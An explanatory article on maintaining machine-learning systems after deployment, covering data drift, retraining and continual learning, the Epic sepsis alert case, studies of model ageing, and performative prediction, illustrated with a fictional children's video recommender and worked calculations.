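# Maintaining machine-learning systems after deployment: drift, retraining, re-auditing and what a standard would require

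## What maintaining a learned system involves

In machine learning, a training procedure fits a mathematical function, called a model, to past examples, so engineers don't have to write the rules that turn an input into an output. Deployment is the period when the trained model is in real use, which can last for years. Maintenance is the work of keeping the system acceptable during that period: monitoring it, updating it, having it independently examined again (a re-audit), returning to an earlier version (a rollback) and eventually retiring it.

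A learned system that was sound when released can become harmful long afterwards. The world may change, the system's own outputs may shape the data it next learns from, or an update may break something that worked. These problems may not produce an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes systems that stay online and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng warns engineers in *Developing AI Products Part 5* that a first deployment may be only the halfway point.

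### From past data to a deployed model

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. People go through a collection of photographs and attach the correct answer, the label, to each. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write x_i for the i-th photograph, y_i for its label, f_θ for the model with parameters θ, and ℓ for a penalty on wrong answers. Training then searches for the θ that makes the average penalty over the n past examples,

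(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

as small as possible. Nowhere does this contain a description of a cat. What the model does with a new photograph depends on the examples, the shape of the formula and the choice of penalty.

Engineers then check the model on photographs that they kept out of training. ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard on AI life cycles, separates validation data, used to choose among candidate models, from test data, used to find out whether the chosen model works on new cases. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). A score on either set holds for one distribution, meaning how often each kind of input and outcome occurs in the data. The standard gives the example of a model that seemed to recognise wolves but was detecting snow, because all the wolf pictures in its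 training data came from winter. More pictures from the same collection would have confirmed the good score. Only pictures from somewhere else would expose the fault, and a deployed model receives such pictures whether or not anyone has planned for them.

The running example is a fictional service that recommends videos to young children and lets anyone upload them. A model called the suitability classifier first scores each upload between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsuitable, and the service blocks everything above 0.7. A second model, the predictor, estimates how many minutes a given child will watch each remaining video, and the service puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top of the screen. The company retrains the predictor every night on what children watched, but updates the classifier only a few times a year, when its reviewers have labelled enough new uploads.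 Violent videos did reach small children through the recommendations of a real service, YouTube.

The company wants children to enjoy suitable videos and parents to trust the service. Nobody can record that as a number millions of times a day, so the company uses watch time as a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model optimises in place of what its operators want.

The watch-time model gets its labels for free, minutes after each prediction, when the child stops watching. The suitability classifier gets a label only when a person watches the video and judges it. ISO/IEC 5338 calls for these people to know the subject and follow a strictly controlled process, which makes the labels slow and expensive to produce. The company can therefore see within a day that its watch-time predictions are getting worse, but may not learn the same about its classifier for weeks.

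### Frozen, retrained in batches, or continually learning

The simplest way to run a model is to freeze it, which means training it once and then leaving it unchanged. The operator can test it without hurry, and the model in use is the one that passed the tests. The risk is that it goes out of date. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course page for engineers, gives the example of a model trained on data from July and August to predict flower purchases. It works for several months but fails badly around Valentine's Day. A frozen recommender would have the same trouble with any cartoon that became popular after its training data ended. Google advises monitoring the inputs even of a frozen model, since few datasets stay as constant as their owners expect.

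Retraining in batches means fitting the model again on newer data, every night or every quarter, and deploying the result. This keeps the model current, but in Google's words, "You must build, test, and release a new product all the time." Errors from a buggy training job or a night of corrupted records will reach the next version unless a test catches them, so the operator also needs to keep earlier snapshots to return to. The invented company releases a new version of its predictor 365 times a year. An outside auditor who spends two weeks examining one version will report on a model that the company replaced thirteen days earlier.

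In continual learning, the model updates from new data during use, without a separate release for each change. ISO/IEC (2022), the international vocabulary for AI, defines it as incremental training during the operation phase. It allows the fastest adaptation but removes the chance to test each new version before it reaches users. For example, a burst of unusual viewing by some children could change what others see ten minutes later. Where such a system runs without human involvement, ISO/IEC 5338 calls for automated rollback at set thresholds but leaves the organisation to choose them.

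Sources don't consistently separate retraining from continual learning. Google's "dynamic training" covers both frequent retraining and continual learning, and ISO/IEC 5338 counts regular automated retraining as one form of continuous learning. It is still useful to distinguish them by whether each new version goes through a release, because a bad version can be stopped there by a person or a test. A company that retrains every night and deploys the result unchecked still has releases, but without that check its risks are close to those of continual learning.

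### Why ordinary software maintenance does not carry over

Software engineers have sorted maintenance into types for half a century. Bhatia, Eghan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Change Taxonomy for Machine Learning Pipelines*, trace the scheme to work by Swanson in 1976, which distinguished corrective, adaptive and perfective changes. The general standard on software life cycles, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207:2017, adds preventive ones. The specialised standard is number 14764, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2022). Its final draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2021), defines the types as follows:

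- Corrective maintenance repairs problems that someone has discovered. Emergency maintenance, a stopgap that keeps a system running until the proper repair, counts as a kind of it.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps a product usable when its environment changes, for instance after an upgrade of the operating system.
- Perfective maintenance improves performance, maintainability or the information that users get.
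- Preventive maintenance removes latent faults before they show up in the live system.
- Additive maintenance, which some organisations do not separate from perfective work, brings in new functions.

Much of the recommender fits this scheme. It has an app, a database and billing code, and the learned part may be small. Engineers at Google estimate that a mature system can end up at most 5 per cent machine-learning code. The "corrective" category is harder to apply to the learned part. According to the draft's note, a repair makes the product satisfy "defined system requirements". If the billing code charges a parent twice, an engineer can compare the invoice with the written rule, find the faulty line and change it. The suitability classifier has no such rule. If the company had been able to state, in terms of pixels and sounds, which videos are unfit for a four-year-old, it would have programmed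 that rule instead of training a classifier.

Learned systems can have written, testable requirements. ISO/IEC 5338 gives the example of telling a cat from a dog in 90 per cent of daytime photographs that show the whole animal, which anyone with suitable photographs can test. But this requirement sets only an average success rate. Suppose 10,000 videos arrive each day, 50 of them unsuitable, and the company requires its classifier to block 98 per cent of the unsuitable ones. A classifier that exactly meets the target lets one through every day, and the requirement doesn't specify which. Two versions can both meet it and let through entirely different videos, so an update can pass its test and still let through a kind of video that the old version reliably blocked. The company also can't set the figure at the outset and hold its engineers to it, as a buyer of ordinary software would. *From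 Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), an account of a public-sector project, notes that nobody can guarantee or even estimate a model's accuracy in advance.

The second difficulty is that a repair to one part of a learned system also affects other parts. The standard reference is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015). The paper uses technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that moving fast in software creates later, and argues that machine learning builds up this debt in unusual ways. Systems that are quick and cheap to deploy become difficult and expensive to maintain. Engineers keep ordinary programs manageable by dividing them into parts with strict boundaries, so they can change one part at a time. A trained model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input can alter how the model uses the others.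 The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extends it to training settings, sampling methods and data selection.

A small calculation shows the mechanism. Let the watch-time predictor use two inputs, both measured as deviations from their average: x1, how much the child has watched this channel before, and x2, how many other children finished the video. Suppose training gives

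predicted minutes above average = 3·x1 + 1·x2.

A new privacy rule now requires the company to delete x1. This changes forecasts even for children with an average history on the channel, because the two inputs tend to move together. When x2 is higher by one unit, x1 is higher by half a unit on average. When the company retrains without x1, ordinary least-squares fitting, which minimises the average squared error, shifts the missing influence onto x2. The weight of x2 becomes 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. For a child with an average history, x1 = 0, and a video with x2 = 2, the old forecast was 2 minutes above average and the new one is 5, even though x1 contributed nothing to the old forecast. Real predictors can have thousands of inputs, and nobody traces such shifts by hand.

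The same thing happens between components. Sculley and colleagues warn that a manually set threshold can become invalid when a new model is trained. Suppose a new version of the suitability classifier ranks videos better but gives lower scores throughout, so a violent clip that used to score 0.74 now scores 0.66. The threshold is still 0.7, so the clip gets through. An engineer who inspected the classifier and the threshold separately would find nothing wrong with either.

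The 2015 paper reports engineering experience without measurements and acknowledges that technical debt has no strict metric. Bhatia and colleagues provide some data on a narrower point, that the existing categories of software change don't fully cover machine learning. They classified 917 changes to machine-learning code that accompanied research papers, starting from an established list of change types for ordinary software. They had to add two top-level categories, one for data and one for managing dependencies on other software, and nine subcategories specific to machine learning, such as parameter tuning and changes to input data. Because research code differs greatly from a service with millions of users, these results are evidence of what kinds of change exist but provide little evidence of how often operators make them.

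### Where the changes come from

A deployed system can go wrong because the world, the data pipeline or the model has changed. The world changes when, for example, a new cartoon appears, school holidays begin or uploaders learn what gets past the filter. Engineers use the term "drift" for the resulting shifts in the data, and there are several kinds.

The pipeline, which collects and prepares data, can change even when nothing in the world has. An app update might start counting the minutes when videos autoplay with nobody watching. Sculley and colleagues describe a shop that switches to new product numbers but keeps the old ones as a second input. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them. Improvements can also cause harm. Ng gives the example of a building site where one model detects people and another checks whether each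 person is wearing a hard hat. A better person detector gives the second model pictures unlike those it trained on, so the whole system may get worse.

The operator changes the model itself deliberately, by retraining it, changing its design or setting a different threshold. Ng also lists changed requirements, such as when a safety rule that allowed five seconds without a hard hat is tightened to three. This is a human decision, and it leads to a change in the model because someone has to revise the old labels and retrain.

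All three can produce the same decline on a chart, but they need different remedies. If children's tastes have changed, newer data will help and a rollback will make matters worse. If the app is logging minutes that nobody watched, retraining will build the error into the model. If last night's training run failed, a rollback is the right remedy. Nightly retraining makes the diagnosis harder because any change in the world or the pipeline becomes part of the model within a day. The recommendations also influence what children watch, which creates a feedback loop.

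*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on AI agents that operate a computer's programs through the screen, divides maintenance much as it is divided for recommenders: the model, the environment of changing interfaces and permission prompts, and the surrounding ecosystem. It argues that maintenance "governs whether earlier assurance survives change".

Official texts recognise that this work is necessary but give operators little guidance on how to do it. The software maintenance standard applies to every kind of software and expressly does not specify how to carry out the tasks it describes. ISO/IEC 5338 adds retraining and monitoring for drift, but leaves each organisation to decide how often to check. Research does not offer much firmer guidance. Of the 78 sources in which Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine tested theirs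 in live production. Why is there so little guidance on the longest stage of a system's life? And what would a standard have to contain for an inspector to be able to visit the company behind the recommender and establish whether it was complying?

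## Drift and when it does damage

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed model meets. Some drift ruins a model and some makes no difference to it. To tell the kinds apart, write X for an input, such as an uploaded video, and Y for its label, here "suitable" or "unsuitable". P(X) stands for how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) for how often each label occurs, and P(Y | X) for the probability of a label given the input. The joint distribution of inputs and labels then factors in two ways:

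P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The kinds of drift differ in which factor changes. The definitions below follow *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the examples use the fictional video service.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Stop-motion films with toys become popular and make up more of the uploads. A toy film that was suitable last year is still suitable.
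- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. A rival service expels its worst uploaders, who move to this one, and the share of unsuitable uploads rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent. The unsuitable videos look the way unsuitable videos always did.
- Concept drift: P(Y | X) changes. A thumbnail of a well-known cartoon character used to mean a harmless episode, and now it sometimes fronts a violent video.

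Concept drift can also affect the watch-time predictor. If children tire of a cartoon, the same child will watch the same video for fewer minutes than before.

Label shift matters even though the classifier recognises each class as well as before. When it meets its 98 per cent target, it lets through one of the 50 unsuitable videos that arrive each day. If it also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the 9,950 suitable ones, about 9 per cent of the videos it blocks are unsuitable. If unsuitable uploads rise to 200 a day, four get through, and 29 per cent of the blocked videos are unsuitable. The shift changes P(Y | X) for any video that could belong to either class, so it can look like concept drift. Dolin and colleagues distinguish the two by requiring P(X) to stay fixed in concept drift. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, drop that condition and note that the kinds of drift rarely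 occur alone.

Whether a change counts as concept drift or covariate shift also depends on the model's input. If the classifier receives only the thumbnail and title, a violent video behind a familiar thumbnail is an old input whose correct label has changed, which is concept drift. If the classifier receives every frame, the same video is a new input, which is covariate shift.

### What each does to accuracy

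Suppose the classifier does work from thumbnails and titles. It is right on 95 per cent of uploads in familiar formats and on 60 per cent of toy films, which are new to it. If toy films make up a share w of all uploads, its overall accuracy is

0.95 · (1 − w) + 0.60 · w = 0.95 − 0.35w.

When toy films grow from 10 to 50 per cent of uploads, accuracy falls from 91.5 to 77.5 per cent, and the errors in 10,000 uploads rise from 850 to 2,250. The correct label for each film has not changed, and neither has the classifier's accuracy on each format. Overall accuracy falls because the classifier is 35 points less accurate on toy films than on the other format. If it had been equally accurate on both, an increase in the share of toy films would not have affected overall accuracy. The company can fix this by labelling a batch of toy films and retraining, and all its old labels remain valid.

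Uploaders can also deceive the classifier while toy films stay at 10 per cent. Suppose that each day, 90 familiar thumbnails that would once have appeared on harmless episodes appear on violent videos instead, and the classifier passes all 90. Accuracy falls only from 91.5 to 90.6 per cent. A chart of the incoming thumbnails would not show the change, because the same pictures arrive in the same proportions. The old labels now contribute to the errors, because they train the classifier to treat these thumbnails as safe. New labels help only partly, because a classifier that receives only the thumbnail cannot separate a harmless video from a violent one with the same thumbnail. To separate them, the company would have to give the classifier the video itself.

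### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in timing and can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give hospital examples of each in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal. When a hospital switches to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes, a model built on the old codes may be wrong from the day of the change. The gradual spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, has made models that predict heart disease less accurate. Influenza is an example of recurring drift because it returns every winter.

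Recurring drift can be hard to see in the data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found a yearly cycle in the errors of some models that predicted flight delays and hospital waits, although the data showed no sign of seasons. When they trained the same neural network on three months of weather records instead of a full year, its errors followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks. If the video service retrained its classifier only on the latest three months of uploads, the training data would contain no Halloween costumes or fake blood when October came round again. But a longer history includes more outdated examples.

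### Drift, degradation and harm

Drift concerns the data. Degradation is a fall in a model's measured performance, and Dolin and colleagues define it with a tolerance: if M is a measure such as accuracy, the model has degraded when

M(before) − M(after) > τ,

where the operator chooses τ, the largest acceptable drop. Harm is what happens to people, and neither P nor M measures it directly.

In the two invented cases above, the larger drop in accuracy does less harm. This can happen because accuracy counts a blocked cartoon and an admitted violent clip as one error each. Toy films lower the classifier's accuracy by 14 points, but if only 50 of the 10,000 uploads are unsuitable, at least 2,200 of its 2,250 errors are suitable videos that it blocked. Uploaders lose an audience and children miss some toy films. The deceptive thumbnails lower accuracy by less than one point but put 90 more violent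 videos a day within children's reach.

Drift can also leave performance unchanged. Vela and colleagues found models of patient traffic and of weather whose errors hardly changed for several years, despite a downward trend in the patient data and large seasonal swings in the weather. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring method designed to raise an alarm only for shifts that make a model worse. An operator who retrains at every sign of drift will pay for many unnecessary new versions, each of which could break something.

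Overall accuracy can hold steady while a system gets worse for one group. Suppose 90 per cent of uploaded videos are in English and 10 per cent in Polish, and the classifier is right on 92 per cent of the English videos and 90 per cent of the Polish ones. A year later the figures are 93 and 81. Overall accuracy is 91.8 per cent both times, but the error rate on Polish videos has nearly doubled.

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, found something similar in a public collection of online comments. A general measure of change in the text between earlier and later comments came to 0.0775, far below their alarm threshold of 0.30, and their classifier flagged almost the same share of comments as toxic. Yet the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and toxic comments that the classifier missed had risen by 1.2 points as a share of all comments.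 The alarm stayed off partly because of where the researchers set the threshold, which they describe as an operating choice. In a second test, with comments from a different source, the general measure reached 0.28 and raised no alarm, although missed toxic comments had risen by 13 points.

A model can do harm without drifting. If the watch-time predictor correctly forecasts that a frightening video will hold a four-year-old's attention, it is accurate and harmful from its first day. Monitoring for change can't detect a fault that was present when monitoring began. A well-known hospital case involves both this kind of fault and real drift.

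### The sepsis alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its automatic alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert ran on a model from Epic Systems, a hospital-records software company, and nurses had reported too many alarms. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, the patient population had changed with COVID-19, and so had the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The first kind of change is called covariate shift, and the second, in which the same symptom comes to indicate a different illness, is called concept drift.

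Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, in the three weeks before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

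The missing patients explain only part of that. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to 14 per cent (953/6,634) without changing the number of alerts. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, or patients whose illness resembled sepsis in the model's inputs. The study is good evidence of drift and of extra work for nurses, but it did not measure how many alerts were correct, so it doesn't establish that the model had degraded. Some of the additional patients flagged may well have needed urgent attention.

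The model had also been poor before the pandemic. It missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases among patients admitted to the Michigan hospital in 2018 and 2019. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to the model having learned more from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis than from signs of the illness itself. According to the paper, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but this fell to 63 per cent on data from before doctors suspected sepsis and 53 per cent on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. An alert that arrives after a doctor already suspects sepsis is of little use, even if the data are stable. A comparison of the model's performance in 2018 and 2019 could therefore have shown no decline even though the model was bad.

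Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They compared the two versions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, and the original's was between 0.65 and 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

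### How fast models age

The most cited evidence that models get worse with age is the study by Vela and colleagues. They took 32 datasets from four fields: weather in Basel, waiting times at hospital clinics, flight delays at US airports and share prices. To each they applied four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear one to a neural network, which gave 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. They picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen number of days later, dT. The outcome was the ratio of the later error to the original one,

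E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled. The researchers used only models that predicted well at the start and only data without abrupt changes. They still found degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs.

In some pairs the error grew slowly, while in others it stayed low for a year and then rose sharply. On one weather dataset, a neural network failed in this second way while a linear model trained on the same records stayed accurate throughout. Sometimes the typical error barely changed but the spread widened, so individual predictions became less reliable.

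If drift means any change in P(X, Y), the expected error of a frozen model can't change without drift. That error is the model's error on each case, weighted by how often the case occurs, and the model's answers stay the same. A lasting rise therefore implies that the data changed, even if no chart showed it. Under this definition, Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift and that "data drifts alone cannot be used to explain model failures". Their results do support a more practical claim, that the amount of visible drift is a poor guide to the amount of damage because models differ so much in how sensitive they are to drift.

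The 91 per cent figure is the share of pairs that got worse, and it doesn't show the average size of the decline. Fifteen of the 32 datasets cover airports and eleven cover shares, which rise and fall together, so the study has fewer than 32 independent datasets. All of the models predict a number from a table of records, and none handles video or language.

Holzinger and Colletti tested image and text models, training each on all the data up to a given period and scoring it on every later one. The largest losses came on a collection of 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, where the task was to tell male from female pupils. The most accurate networks scored about 93 per cent on the period they had trained up to and about 79 per cent on later years. The simplest network lost only 7 points but started from a much lower score. When the task was to sort scientific abstracts from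 2000 to 2025 by subject, most models lost about 3 points on the measure used. On the portraits, and on a third dataset of product reviews, the models that did best at the time of training tended to lose the most, so a company that releases the model with the highest test score may be choosing the one whose performance will fall furthest. They ran no formal significance tests and did not match the networks for size. The losses are averages over all later periods, which for the portraits can be decades after the training data ends.

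A classifier in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) is a closer match for the watch-time predictor because it also predicts popularity, as a recommender must. It predicts which questions on the forum network Stack Exchange will attract many responses and views. When the classifier was trained once and then frozen, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks, so by the end it ranked questions slightly worse than guessing would have. This result comes from one model in one experiment.

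In medicine the losses can be smaller and slower. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms after roughly nine years without an update than it would have in its original period.

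*HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance when hate-speech classifiers were applied to posts written long after their training data. Part of such a drop can come from how researchers score the models. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 of OpenAI's GPT-4o for detecting hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts.

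The mix of posts in the test also changed, as the results for another model, FLAN-T5-small, show. It never correctly flagged a hateful post in any year, yet its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. For a model that calls everything harmless, that score equals 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of harmless posts. So p must have risen from about 50 to about 71 per cent, which is label shift. If GPT-4o had caught the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017, and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones, the new mix alone would have lowered its score from 0.76 to about 0.63, which is about four-fifths of the apparent decline. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, later than every post in the test, so outdated training data can't explain the decline.

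In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether engineers could forecast how a model needs to change and adjust it in advance, using news, scientific papers, satellite images and portraits. They averaged the parameters of past versions, shrank the latest parameters, or extended the parameters' recent trend into the future. No method consistently beat using the latest version. They also found that, on news summaries, a model trained once in January 2012 ended up with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) 30 per cent higher than that of a model updated every month.

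These studies support the claim that frozen models tend to get worse, but they give no rate that an operator could adopt. The losses range from about 3 points over many years to a complete loss of predictive value within one year. Researchers use the school portraits as a standard test of drift because the portraits change over time. Children's video differs from most of the datasets because some uploaders study the filter and adapt to it.

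An operator can get a better estimate from its own records. Vela and colleagues recommend testing for ageing before release, and the video service could do this by training its classifier on uploads up to January, then scoring it on each month from February. It would need labels for every month, broken down by format and language so that a decline in one of them isn't lost in the average. The estimate would still cover only the kinds of change that occurred in the stored period; Michigan's records from 2019, for example, contained no patients with COVID-19.

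## Models that shape their own training data

A recommender's own predictions cause some of the drift in its data. When the fictional service puts a video at the top of the screen because it predicts a long watch time, more children start the video, and the extra minutes go into that night's training data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default, therefore charges the applicant more interest, and so makes default more likely. The influence can also make the prediction less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service whose fastest route becomes congested because so many drivers follow its advice.

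### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary training assumes a single distribution of data and looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average penalty on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution with a distribution map, D(θ). For each choice of parameters, it gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results once a model with those parameters is in use. The relevant score for a model is then its average penalty on the data it brings about, the performative risk:

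PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

An operator can't minimise this directly, because it sees D(θ) only for models it has already deployed. It can retrain. The formal name for this is repeated risk minimisation:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces yields the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these properties can differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the penalty is the squared error. The actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction moves the coin.

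With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads when X = +1, which matches how often the coin lands heads.

The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. A model with this value gives heads a probability of 83 per cent, but the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

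Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways to reach a low error, learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the existing data, while steering changes the data so that errors are smaller. Retraining only fits each model to the data that the previous one produced. But if the video company tested many predictors on real children and kept the one with the lowest error, it could end up choosing one that makes children more predictable, for instance by showing each child only one kind of cartoon.

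Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the data an operator collects give no reason to change the model, even if a much better one exists.

### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable point. In the simplified form that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present, it uses three quantities:

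- ε, the sensitivity of the data. When the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure for distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other.
- γ, the curvature of the penalty. The penalty must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least γ, so there is always one clear best model.
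- L, the smoothness of the penalty, which limits how much its slope can change when a data point changes.

If ε < γ/L, retraining converges to a unique stable point θ_PS, and after k rounds

‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εL/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

Retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If εL/γ is 0.5, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable point. A small ε also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one, provided the penalty doesn't jump when the data change slightly.

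Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 1 and 0 forever and is wrong every time, like a navigation service that sends all drivers down one road on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

The framework also covers people who adapt their inputs to a model. Perdomo and colleagues consider loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score. An uploader who changes a thumbnail to pass the suitability classifier does much the same. The theorem also applies to such adaptation if the response is weak enough.

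These conditions are hard for a real recommender to meet. Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex penalties. The map D(θ) has no memory, so the same model must produce the same data whenever the operator deploys it, but children's habits may change over a year of using a recommender. It is also far from obvious that the model's influence on the data is weak when the model decides what appears on the screen.

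### A recursion for watch time

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the requirement that the influence be small, and uses watch time as the example. Suppose that the average watch time of a video is

α · s + β · f_t,

where f_t is the current prediction. The stable signal s is the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's own appeal, and α is its weight. The coefficient β measures the feedback: a higher prediction puts the video in a more prominent place, and children watch it for longer.

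The company may also add a penalty δ on large predictions, a technique known as regularisation. For each video, training then picks the number a that minimises the average of (a − Y)² + δa², where Y is the observed watch time. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + δ)a = the average of Y, and therefore

f_{t+1} = (α · s + β · f_t) / (1 + δ).

Setting f_{t+1} equal to f_t gives the only value at which retraining can settle, α · s / (1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the remaining distance by β/(1 + δ), so predictions converge only if |β| < 1 + δ. Here are the results in minutes for α = 0.2 and s = 1, starting from a prediction of zero:

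| β | δ | After 1 night | After 10 nights | After 30 nights | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.19 | 236 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With β = 0.9, the model ends up predicting 2.0 minutes, and children watch for 2.0 minutes. Only 0.2 of those minutes come from the video's own appeal, and the other 1.8 from its place on the screen.

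With β = 1.2 and no penalty, predictions grow without limit. The formula must eventually fail because no child can watch endless video, but engineers would first see predictions rise night after night. A penalty of 0.5 stops this growth but makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The prediction settles at 0.67 minutes, while children actually watch for 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.67 = 1.0 minutes. Every prediction is too low by the same factor, so the order of the videos doesn't change.

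Hardt concludes that retraining finds the stable signal even when the model's own influence is much stronger, but that it preserves only the ranking of videos, not the absolute numbers. If the service needs only the ranking, it can rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Retraining then converges on the right order for any positive β, although more slowly when the feedback is strong.

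This result depends on two conditions that a recommender could easily break. Every kind of video must keep reaching some viewers, because a video that nobody sees gets no watch time and the model can't correct a forecast that was too low. The feedback must also be equally strong for all videos. Hardt works out the case where it varies and finds that each video settles at a level set by its own β. A video with a signal of 0.8 and a β of 0.95 settles at 3.2 minutes, ahead of one with a signal of 1.0 and a β of 0.9, which settles at 2.0. A lurid thumbnail could have this effect if it attracts few children from the bottom of a list but many from the top.

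An operator can estimate β from three successive versions of its model. If the predictions for a video are 0, 0.2 and 0.38, the second change divided by the first is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9, which is β when δ = 0. This works only if nothing else changes between versions, so the start of the school holidays could distort the estimate. A randomised experiment is more reliable. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random and measured the effect on tens of thousands of clicks. Hardt cites this work as evidence that a model's influence in real settings is too large to treat as a small error.

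### Accurate predictions, harmful rankings

Suppose a violent video holds attention better than a harmless one, with a signal of 1.5 instead of 1.0. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, the violent video settles at 3.0 minutes and the harmless one at 2.0. With β = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, they settle at 1.0 and 0.67 minutes. In both cases, retraining ends up ranking the violent video first.

Even if the violent video is a new upload with a predicted watch time of zero and the harmless one is already at 2.0, the violent video overtakes it at the eleventh retraining. The error in the violent video's prediction shrinks every night until then, so a chart of predicted against actual watch time would show the model improving.

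Hardt suggests that the stable signal might represent a video's quality. In the equation, however, it is whatever keeps children watching regardless of placement, which may include shock or fear. Convergence restores accuracy on the proxy target, but it can't be used to judge whether a video is suitable for a four-year-old, because the recursion doesn't include suitability.

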